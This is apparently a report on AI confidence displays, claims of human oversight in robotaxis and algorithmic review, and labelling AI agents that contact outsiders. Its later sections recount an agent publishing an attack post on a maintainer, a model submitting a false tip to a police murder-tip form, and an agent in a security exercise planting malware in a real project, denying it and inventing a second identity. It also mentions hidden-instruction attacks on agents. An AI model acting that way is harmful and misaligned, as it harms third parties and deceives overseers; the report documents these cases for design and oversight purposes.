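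When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved on both measures, but their own final answers did not become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to find a better one. A confidence display is most useful to someone who can look the answer up, ask a colleague or wait.

The effect of expressing doubt may also depend on whether the AI system does so in the first person. In September 2023, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of these people had help from an AI search tool that was right on only four of the questions. For some, half of the tool's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, the doubt was impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

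| What people saw | Questions they answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI answers | 74% |
| AI answers without doubt | 64% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 68% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 73% |

Only doubt expressed in the first person worked significantly better than AI answers without doubt, and it also made people less willing to use the tool. The doubt appeared at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Because the tool was wrong half the time, almost anything that made people hesitate would have helped. If a tool is right 95 per cent of the time, random doubt mostly makes people check correct answers.

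A much larger experiment suggests that a small label does little. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers contained serious errors, such as advice to start a blood-pressure drug at five times the correct dose. Each screenshot had a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble, sources, sources with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing added.

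People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and of those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The difference is tiny, given that the percentage version showed 85 per cent for high confidence and 30 per cent for low. Each participant saw only one example, so they had no second label to compare it with, and they did not have to act on the answer. The experiment therefore measured first impressions, not how the labels would affect somebody about to take the drug.

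### Numbers, words, colours, silence and questions

A number is the easiest format to check, because an operator can compare it with records. It also lets users decide how much confidence they require. But people disagree about what the number measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, who variously took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, or how closely it followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified". If the operator has recorded how often the system was right, a display could avoid this confusion by reporting a track record, such as "Of the last 200 orders marked like this, 170 were right".

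Words are quick to take in, and people react strongly to them. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 per cent with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 per cent with "I am certain it's". Few people could say how "pretty sure" differs from "fairly sure". A product that uses words should therefore use three or four fixed phrases, tie each to a measured range, and stop the model from improvising others.

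Colour bands, such as green, amber and red, are even quicker to read and suit a long list of orders, but everything within a band looks the same. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores helped users calibrate their trust but did not improve their decisions, because users could not tell right outputs from wrong ones within the same band. Colour bands also need a word or symbol for people who cannot distinguish the colours.

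Instead of showing a single score, a system can mark which parts of an answer are doubtful, but studies conflict on whether this helps. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three measures on 400 people: highlighting uncertain passages, adding a disclaimer and leaving the answer implicit. *PaperTrail* (2026), summarising controlled tests of such measures, reports that highlighting words or withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance, but often took users more time and did not reliably help them choose what to rely on. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people more likely to agree with the AI but no better at finding errors. They may have agreed more because marking a few words as doubtful makes the rest look checked.

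An AI system can also abstain from answering when its confidence is low. This protects even users who ignore labels, but it also withholds some right answers. If assistant C withheld every answer it rated at 40 per cent, it would drop three wrong answers and two right ones, and four of the remaining five would be right. Assistant A would have to answer everything or nothing. A system that abstains should also give its reason, because not every refusal comes from low confidence. Many of the refusals that ffrench-Constant and colleagues recorded came from models declining to quote copyrighted books.

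For an agent, asking for help is often better than abstaining, because the job still gets done. It makes sense to ask when the expected cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of the question:

(1 − confidence) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

The bakery's agent is 70 per cent sure it should order 60 sacks. If a wrong order would waste £150 of flour and a question takes £3 of the owner's time, the expected cost of not asking is 0.30 × £150 = £45, so the agent should ask. With these costs, it should ask whenever its confidence is below 98 per cent, assuming the owner knows the right number.

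This rule needs good calibration and discrimination. An agent that reports 99 per cent confidence when it is right 80 per cent of the time would never ask. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual calibration measures miss much of this, because agents repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, check their work or seek help. But an agent that asks too often can make people careless, as with Claude Code's approval requests.

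The bakery's agent could combine these formats. When its confidence is below the threshold, it would ask the owner and give a reason she can act on: "Last week's sales are missing. Is 60 sacks right?" She would then know what to look for, which she could not learn from "70 per cent". Above the threshold, the agent would send the order and list it with its track record.

### Why confidence in each step misleads

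An agent's task may take dozens of steps, and a display that shows confidence in the current step can make the whole task look much safer than it is. If each of 20 steps has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

When an AI system shows "95 per cent" confidence at each of 20 steps, the result is more likely than not to contain an error, but a user may expect it to be about 95 per cent reliable. For the whole task to reach 95 per cent, each step would have to be right about 99.7 per cent of the time.

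The steps in a real task are seldom independent. If every error came from one misreading of the instructions, the steps would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of getting the whole task right could be as high as 95 per cent. An agent may also catch its own mistakes. If it fixed four in every five, it would get each step right 99 per cent of the time and the whole task right about 82 per cent of the time. So a designer cannot work out how reliable an agent will be on a whole task from its success rate on single steps alone.

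Sánchez's main test shows how inaccurate such a calculation can be. Agents answered each of 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents three times. Each question required two to five linked look-ups, such as finding the version of a fund's rules in force on a certain date, then the relevant clause, then the fund's value. These are the shares of correct answers when the agents had to search the whole set, including irrelevant files.

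| Model | Two look-ups | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 78% | 75% | 67% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 82% | 68% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 70% | 67% | 38% |

If each look-up succeeded independently at the rate implied by Gemini's result on two-look-up questions, Gemini should have got about 80 per cent of the five-look-up questions right, but it got 38 per cent. Longer questions are probably harder in other ways, for example because the agent has to work out what to look for next. These figures are rough, because only seven questions needed five look-ups and Sánchez found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how the grading software matched answers.

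Sánchez also reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. How a search ended was a better guide to accuracy. GPT-5.6-sol was right 88 per cent of the time when it chose to stop searching, but only 44 per cent of the time when it used up its search allowance and had to answer. For Fable 5 the figures were 87 and 72 per cent. An agent's software can record how a search ended without relying on the model's own estimate of its confidence, and a warning such as "Ran out of time before checking every file" is easy to understand.

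A display for an agent should therefore show confidence in the finished task, based on how often the agent has completed similar tasks correctly. It can also show which step is most likely to be wrong. If the agent has no record for tasks of that length, the display should state that instead of multiplying guesses about each step.

### Testing whether a display changes reliance

A good confidence display makes people rely more on an AI system's right outputs and less on its wrong ones. Asking users whether the display makes them trust the product does not test this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that trust is an attitude and reliance is what people do. More of either is harmful when the output is wrong. The test has to measure reliance on right and wrong outputs separately, because average reliance can look acceptable even when the display fails at both.

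*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations of an AI system's answers made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong ones, according to the summary in *PaperTrail*. In a trust survey, people might have rated the explanations higher.

Suppose a company tries two displays on an agent that gets 80 of every 100 invoices right. These figures are invented.

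| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Errors let through per 100 | Right outputs checked per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 80% | 60% | 12 | 16 |
| Display X | 90% | 75% | 15 | 8 |
| Display Y | 75% | 35% | 7 | 20 |

Display X would probably score highest in a trust survey, because people accept more of what the agent produces, but they also miss more errors than they would with no display. Display Y cuts missed errors from 12 to 7 but leads people to check four more correct invoices. It is worth having if missing five errors is worse than making four unnecessary checks and spending time reading the display.

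To run the test, the company needs outputs whose correctness it already knows. Real errors from the agent's past work are best because they come with the confidence the agent stated at the time. If there are too few, the company can plant some. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that put plausible false information into a chatbot's replies and looked for it in people's finished work. Planted errors need realistic confidence figures, because a display that always shows low confidence on them will look better than it is.

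The company should randomly assign people to work with or without the display, let them check the outputs as they normally would, and reward them for correct work. It should record whether they accept, change or check each output, and how long they take. It should separately count invoices that are wrong but marked as highly confident. Like a false "stopping" message in a failure trial with pedestrians, these cases show what happens when people believe a wrong signal.

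The share of wrong outputs also affects the test. Participants who find an error in every second invoice will become suspicious of all of them, which is one reason why results from the 2023 medical experiment may not carry over to a reliable product. But if only one invoice in 50 is wrong, each person sees few errors and the test needs more people. With one wrong invoice per person, the company needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 60 to 40 per cent. It should repeat the test after several weeks of use, because people who have seen "95 per cent" turn out right many times may stop looking at the figure before it falls to 60 per cent.

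## Stating whether a human is in the loop

Companies say "a human is in the loop" when an AI system can refer a question to a person if it is unsure, but they also use the phrase for several weaker arrangements. Someone whose insurance claim was refused may think it means that a person read the claim and agreed with the refusal, when a person could have read it but didn't.

### What the phrase can mean

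Strictly, a "human in the loop" is someone who must act or give approval before a system's action takes effect. Companies also use the phrase for people who advise the system only when it prompts them, who could stop it but may not be watching, or who review a sample of its work the next day.

| What the person does | What an outsider can infer | What may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Operates the system remotely | A person chose this action | That they could see everything relevant |
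| Advises when asked | Help is available if the system detects a problem | That anyone knew about this action |
| Approves each action | Someone could have refused this one | That they examined it |
| Can stop the system | Someone could halt it after noticing a fault | That anyone is watching |
| Reviews afterwards | Someone may find and correct a mistake | That they will find it before it does harm |

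One system can involve people in several of these ways on the same day, so a claim about the whole system may be wrong about a particular action.

### What a robotaxi's remote staff can do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the staff who remotely assist their driverless vehicles. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's staff can only advise its trucks, and a truck that gets no reply makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's staff can approve choices that the vehicle proposes outside its usual driving behaviour. Only for those choices is the arrangement close to having a human in the loop in the strict sense. As a last resort, Tesla's staff may take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Zoox's general counsel wrote that its staff are not "in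 the loop" until the car requests help.

Under the definitions in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, Tesla's staff become remote drivers for the short time they control the car.

Waymo's remote staff only assist its cars. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) says they can see live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. If traffic cones are arranged oddly, the car's software may send an agent a question about which lane is closed. The agent can also request a particular lane or propose a path. NTSB investigators found that after a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

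Waymo's agents cannot steer or brake, and the car can reject a path they propose. The company's letter to Markey gives the example of a car that waited to follow a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. One tool comes closer to remote driving. It lets a specially trained agent prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo had never used it outside training.

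### When the human gives the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. These preliminary findings come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus and that there was no crash.

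All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. In Austin, the car had correctly stopped, but a person's mistake set it moving again. The doubt is justified, at least for questions of fact. A car can reject a path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much less able to reject a person's answer to a question its software could not resolve.

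Markey's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. This agent was in Michigan, but about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local licences, which California accepts, according to the California State Assembly. The typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from Waymo's American centres and 250 from those abroad, a small difference when an agent takes seconds to look at the scene and answer. It would be more useful to know how often agents answer such questions wrongly. The wider problem with school buses has continued, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026.

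### How often people help

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its remote staff step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests would reveal little, because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to publishing only the number of requests, but Markey also asked what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan, which would exclude requests the car resolved by itself.

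California's new reports cover only cars that stop in a traffic lane and need someone to retrieve or drive them. They will not fill the gap because they leave out cars that stop, get advice and then continue by themselves.

The staffing figures reveal a little more. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They cannot be secretly driving the whole fleet. They could still be helping often, because 70 agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo gives about 400,000 rides:

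11,760 × 3,600 / 400,000 ≈ 106 seconds of agent time per ride

A typical exchange lasts only seconds, so the agents have enough time to help on every ride, but they might equally spend most of their shift waiting.

An average also doesn't show what happens when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called to get cars moved spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

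### What passengers and passers-by are told

Waymo tells passengers on a help page, "We monitor all of our active cars". But in its account of remote assistance, it says the agents do not continuously monitor vehicles. Both can be true if the company tracks each car's position and faults without watching it drive, but a passenger who reads the help page could easily believe that somebody is watching the road.

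According to the help page, a paused car may need "a moment to decide how to proceed". A passenger would not learn from this that an agent may be answering a question. Passengers get much better information when an employee has to come and drive the car. They receive a call through the car's speakers, then the employee's name and picture.

Pedestrians get less information about remote staff, though they rarely need it to cross. A resident whose driveway is blocked does need to reach someone, and Gigafact's *Is there a phone number residents can call* (2026) lists two support lines. Police may need to move the car themselves. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that at a shooting in Austin, an officer in contact with Waymo took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving system (ADS) before driving the car to a garage.

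Audacy's *Waymo confirms overseas remote drivers* added to the confusion by reporting that the cars can hand control to remote human drivers, which Waymo denies. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Koopman (2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether the car and its assistant are safe together. "Driver" is the wrong word for someone who cannot brake, and it would mislead a police officer trying to establish who was driving. But Koopman is right to judge the safety of the car and assistant together, because the agent's one-word answer in Austin decided what the car did. "Our staff can answer the car's questions but cannot steer it" would tell a passenger more than either "remote driver" or "fully autonomous".

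### People hidden behind a claim of automation

Some companies have overstated the automation instead of the human's role. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Nate offered to complete purchases at any online shop with one tap, and Saniger had told investors that AI did the work. According to the indictment, the true automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Nate had raised more than $40 million.

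Nate's customers also had a reason to care, because someone ordering medicine may be comfortable with software filling in the form but not with a stranger reading it. The case also shows why the rate of human involvement matters, since many honest companies use people for exceptions. An outsider cannot distinguish a product that needs a person once in 1,000 orders from one that needs a person every time, unless the company publishes the rate or, as with Waymo, the staffing figures rule out constant human involvement.

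At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people assisted them remotely. A guest filmed one robot saying, when asked, that a human was assisting it that day. Guests who did not ask could have misjudged the robots' abilities.

When the robot maker 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it told buyers that an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset could operate the robot for chores it had not learned. An employee operating the robot can also see into the home. A visiting neighbour has not agreed to this, even if the owner has, so the robot itself should show when a person is looking through its cameras.

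### Trust in oversight and its results

A claim of human oversight makes people more accepting of an automated decision. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, asked people to judge descriptions of public decisions made by algorithms, varying the importance of the decision, the errors and the safeguards. Having a human in the loop made the decisions seem more legitimate, even when the system was likely to make significant errors. The effect was largest for important decisions, such as those about parole and healthcare. Starke and Lünich (2020) found a similar effect among 572 people who read about ways of making European Union policy. Respondents tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate, but when AI was combined with elected politicians, they rated the process and results about as highly as when politicians decided alone.

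These participants judged a description, so they could not tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. Most people who receive a letter about an automated decision are in the same position.

Reviewers often miss the system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They saw the same images as the supposed AI and were free to disagree with it. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and about 45 per cent.

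Reviewers can do better when they have information the system lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls about child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with the help of a risk score. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. The staff did not know this, but they were less likely to follow the score's recommendation when the score was wrong. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

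In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies do harm by giving false assurance. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Green proposes that agencies justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

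A reviewer who catches 45 per cent of errors is better than none if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway. If the agency adopts the algorithm only because there is a reviewer, the reviewer's presence helped to cause the 55 per cent of errors that get through. The Allegheny study does not refute Green, since he asks for evidence about each kind of oversight, and the study is evidence that one kind helped.

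### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
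- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so a company should check which date now applies to its system.

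Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. A bank could therefore comply with Article 14 while nobody looks at most loan applications. If the bank says it complies with the EU's human oversight rules, that does not mean a person considered a particular application.

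Article 14 also focuses on what overseers can do, and sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. The radiologists could override every suggestion, but many still followed the wrong ones. Most robotaxis fall outside the article because the EU regulates vehicles mainly through separate approval rules. A bakery's purchasing agent would also fall outside it, because the agent is not high-risk.

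### Checking the reviewer's time

An outsider can test a claim of human review with simple arithmetic. Suppose a company states that a person reviews every decision, and it has one reviewer for 600 cases in an eight-hour day:

8 × 60 × 60 / 600 = 48 seconds per case

That is the most the reviewer can spend on average, without breaks. The next step is to time a careful review. If reading the file and checking the reasons takes four minutes, one person can review 120 cases a day, a fifth of the total, so the company would need at least five reviewers.

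The reviewer may be careful even though she averages 48 seconds per case. She might spend five seconds on each of 540 routine cases, which would leave more than seven minutes for each of the other 60. This is sensible if the system's confidence scores identify the doubtful cases. If they do not, most of the errors will be in the cases she spent five seconds on. If she works this way, the company should say that a person reviews the cases its system marks as doubtful and glances at the rest.

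Real figures can be far worse than in this example. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting and described the process as a way to speed up routine payments. It would be true to say that a doctor signed each refusal, but a doctor cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

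The check can show that careful review was impossible, but not that it happened, because a reviewer with ten minutes per case may still approve everything, as users of AI agents tend to do.

### What a truthful disclosure would add

A company that mentions a human should state what that person can do and when. "A nurse can overturn this refusal before it takes effect" is a different promise from "a nurse checks a sample of refusals each month". The company should also state what happens if nobody responds. Aurora's truck pulls over, while another system might proceed as if someone had approved.

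The override rate, the share of decisions that reviewers change, shows whether they ever use their power, but it is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a reviewer overturns 6 of 600 decisions, or 1 per cent, and is right each time. She caught every error if the system made only six, but missed 24 if it made 30. The company can check for missed errors by having a second person, who does not know the first decision, examine a random sample of approved cases. If the reviewer missed 24 errors, a sample of 200 would contain about eight. A company should publish the result of this check next to the override rate, with the average time per case.

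Robotaxi companies could produce similar figures. Waymo and Aurora both record every remote session, so they could publish how often a remote agent's answer changed what the vehicle did and how often the answer was wrong. In 2025, Waymo also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote staff, including whether they only assist the vehicle or drive it. The audit is better evidence of what the agents can do than Waymo's own word, but it does not show how often they do it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced a bill that includes reporting requirements for remote assistance.

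A small business can explain its human oversight without publishing statistics. The bakery can replace "supervised by our staff" at the foot of its email to the mill with "Nobody has checked this quantity. The owner can change it until Thursday at 5 pm." If an order for 60 sacks looks odd, the mill then knows to phone before loading them.

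## Telling outsiders that an AI agent is acting

Many people who hear from an AI agent get no warning like the one in the bakery's email, and some learn only weeks later that the sender was an AI. Designers of these warnings have to work out which findings about cars also apply to emails, web forms and code.

### How an agent's message differs from a car

A pedestrian who sees a false "stopping" message can notice that the car isn't slowing, but the recipient of an email has no such cue. The wording or the sender's profile may suggest that an AI wrote it, but an operator who wants to hide this can change both. The recipient can often inspect the finished work instead. For example, the maintainer of a software project can read a submitted change and run it on an isolated computer before deciding whether to accept it. The missing cue therefore matters most when a message contains little to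 inspect. If a mill receives an order that says only "60 sacks, please", it can't tell from the message whether 60 is right.

Agents also use channels that people built for one another. People can recognise a car whoever is driving it, but most readers of an email assume that a person wrote it, so an agent can mislead them without saying anything false. An agent can also open several accounts and appear to be several people.

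Recipients usually have more time than pedestrians, but somebody has to spend that time, and an agent can write faster than people can check. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that one agent worked day and night for 59 hours in February 2026. If such an agent submitted one code change an hour, and each took a maintainer half an hour to review, the reviews would take most of a working week:

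59 × 0.5 = 29.5 hours

A label would let the project put those submissions at the back of the queue. Pedestrians have no comparable use for a marker lamp.

Finally, a marker lamp stays on the car, but an email's footer is lost when someone copies the order into a spreadsheet. News coverage of the same agent provided a real example. According to Shambaugh, a reporter at the news site Ars Technica used AI while covering the story, and the site published plausible quotations from Shambaugh that the AI had made up. He had to point out on his blog that he had never written them.

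The road findings that apply to AI agents are mostly about habit. People in the Leeds simulator relied on the light band after it had been right 18 times, and a clerk could come to rely on a "checked by staff" note in the same way. The share of pedestrians who followed the false light does not carry over, because they had less than three seconds to decide.

A label may also lead people to abuse an agent, just as a marker lamp on an automated car may lead drivers to cut in front of it. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog described many attempts to plant hidden instructions where the agent would read them. A dishonest supplier who learned from a label that it was dealing with the bakery's agent, rather than the baker, could try the same thing.

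### What disclosure costs, and who pays

In an early experiment, people cooperated less with bots when told they were bots. For *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had nearly 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled others.

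Bots posing as humans were better than real humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when they disclosed that they were bots. People remained reluctant to cooperate with the disclosed bots throughout the game, even though the bots were cooperative. Speech Technology's *The Dilemma of AI Transparency* adds that the bot lowered its expectations of partners who kept betraying it and changed its strategy.

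Both players lose when cooperation breaks down, so the people were worse off as well as the bots. But the game could not show the main benefit of disclosure, because a participant who knew her partner was a bot had no mistakes to look out for and no owner to complain to. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted in Nature Middle East (2019), wanted people to have a right to know by default that they are dealing with a bot, or at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. A repeated game for small stakes might not carry that risk, but an email ordering flour would.

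*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 more recent experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, which found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI in their work. Datbot's *AI transparency with customers*, a vendor's blog post, puts the fall in trust at 18 per cent among investors judging an advertiser and 20 per cent among clients of graphic designers.

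The researchers tried to prevent the loss by rewording the disclosure, making it mandatory, and telling people about the AI in advance, but none of these helped. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to reduced legitimacy, meaning that people saw work done with AI as less proper.

Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. This is an argument for owning up, but only if exposure is likely. Suppose that disclosure costs a company 20 points of trust and exposure costs it 30. A company that cares only about its reputation would then keep quiet unless the chance of exposure was above two-thirds:

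20 / 30 ≈ 0.67

Outsiders could rarely prove that an agent wrote a routine email, so a company using the agent would seldom label the email voluntarily. This is a good reason for the law to require labels.

These experiments measured the trust that people lose by disclosing their use of AI, which is different from harm to the recipient. A client who trusts a designer less for using AI may be treating good work unfairly or may be right to look more closely. The participants judged people who had used AI as a tool and remained responsible for the result. They might react differently to an agent that writes to them on its own.

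Experiments on news come closer to measuring the effect on recipients. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments published in 2022 as *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*. People were more likely to judge a headline inaccurate if they thought AI had written it, whether the headline was true or false.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the mill gets 100 orders from agents and 4 are wrong. Without labels, the clerk phones about 5 orders and catches 1 of the mistakes. With labels, she phones about 30 and catches 3. If a missed mistake costs the mill £200 and a call costs £4, labels save it £300:

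2 × £200 − 25 × £4 = £300

If only one order in 200 is wrong, the same calls catch a quarter of an extra mistake per 100 orders, and the mill loses £50:

0.25 × £200 − 25 × £4 = −£50

A label that shows only that an AI was involved therefore becomes less useful as agents improve, but one that also shows which orders are doubtful can stay useful because the clerk can phone about only those.

### The matplotlib dispute

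In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human in the loop for new code and he had written up the task for beginners to practise on. The AI agent behind the account then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name and accusing him of "gatekeeping".

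Shambaugh already knew that he was dealing with an AI agent. Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed a row of crab and lobster emoji on the account's profile. The emoji are an in-joke among users of OpenClaw, a program for running agents. Knowing that it was an agent helped Shambaugh, because he could see that the post was not written by an obsessive person who might come after him. A maintainer who had never heard of OpenClaw might have been frightened by the post, and a plain label would have helped that person more.

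Shambaugh could not find out who ran the agent or whether that person had ordered the attack. The operator came forward anonymously six days later and described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words. The operator denied requesting the post or reading it before it appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that there was no agent and a person wrote the post.

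The name and telephone number of a responsible person would have been more useful than a label reading "AI agent", which could not have settled this. With those details, Shambaugh could have asked on the first day for the post to come down. He did eventually ask the operator to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive. Somebody who wants to stay anonymous will not volunteer a telephone number, so the code-sharing site would have to require one. Even then, the operator could have refused to help.

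People can also pose as agents. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* warns that a huge amount of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, was human activity presented as AI behaviour. Shambaugh cites an early estimate of 54 per cent. Somebody could harass a maintainer and blame a runaway agent, just as a driver could fit a false turquoise lamp in order to watch a film. A label that reads only "AI agent" provides this excuse unless it also names a responsible person.

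The agent's post also persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its post. This is an informal count by the person under attack, but it suggests that labelling a post as AI-written may not stop it from misleading readers. The agent complained in the post that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors", so these readers had good reason to think that an AI had written it. They lacked Shambaugh's side of the story, including the fact that he had meant the task for beginners.

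In this case, the operator would have lost nothing by being honest, because the maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth adding, whoever had written it. An operator might still conclude from the case that it is safer to hide the next agent.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July 2026, the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

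At the time, the police knew nothing about the tip. If it had got past the spam filter, a detective would have had only the text to judge it by. Frightened witnesses may send vague, anonymous tips, so such a tip does not look suspicious.

A label would have let the site reject the tip at once and let the police complain to Anthropic in July, but it would not have shown whether the tip was true. Detectives have to check tips from people too, since those can also be false.

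Rejecting every tip labelled as AI-generated could also lose a real one. A witness who speaks little English might tell an AI assistant what she saw and have it fill in the form. If the label reads "AI-generated", a busy detective may delete her account along with the invented ones. The label "An AI assistant wrote this from what I told it, and I have read it" explains her part and gives the detective a reason to call her.

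In this case, stopping the model before it sent the form would have been better than labelling the tip. An accurate label would have read something like "invented example, no information about the case", and a system able to produce that label could have used the same information to withhold the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of misbehaviour, and rates the impact of the cases it found as minimal. That rating is fair for a tip that nobody read, but a spam filter should not be the only safeguard against invented tips reaching a murder investigation.

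### One agent posing as two people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI left the agents' internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 10 runs out of 122 in which an agent went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. The public versions of the models have filters, so nine in 43 is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

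SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that, in the most serious run, the agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by infecting myNetwork, a real program on the code-sharing site GitHub. It used the name miraholt31 to submit a change containing malware. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed the malware and posted a warning. The agent denied the accusation, altered the code to look harmless, and opened a second account in the name of a German engineer, Lena Brandt, to vouch for the change.

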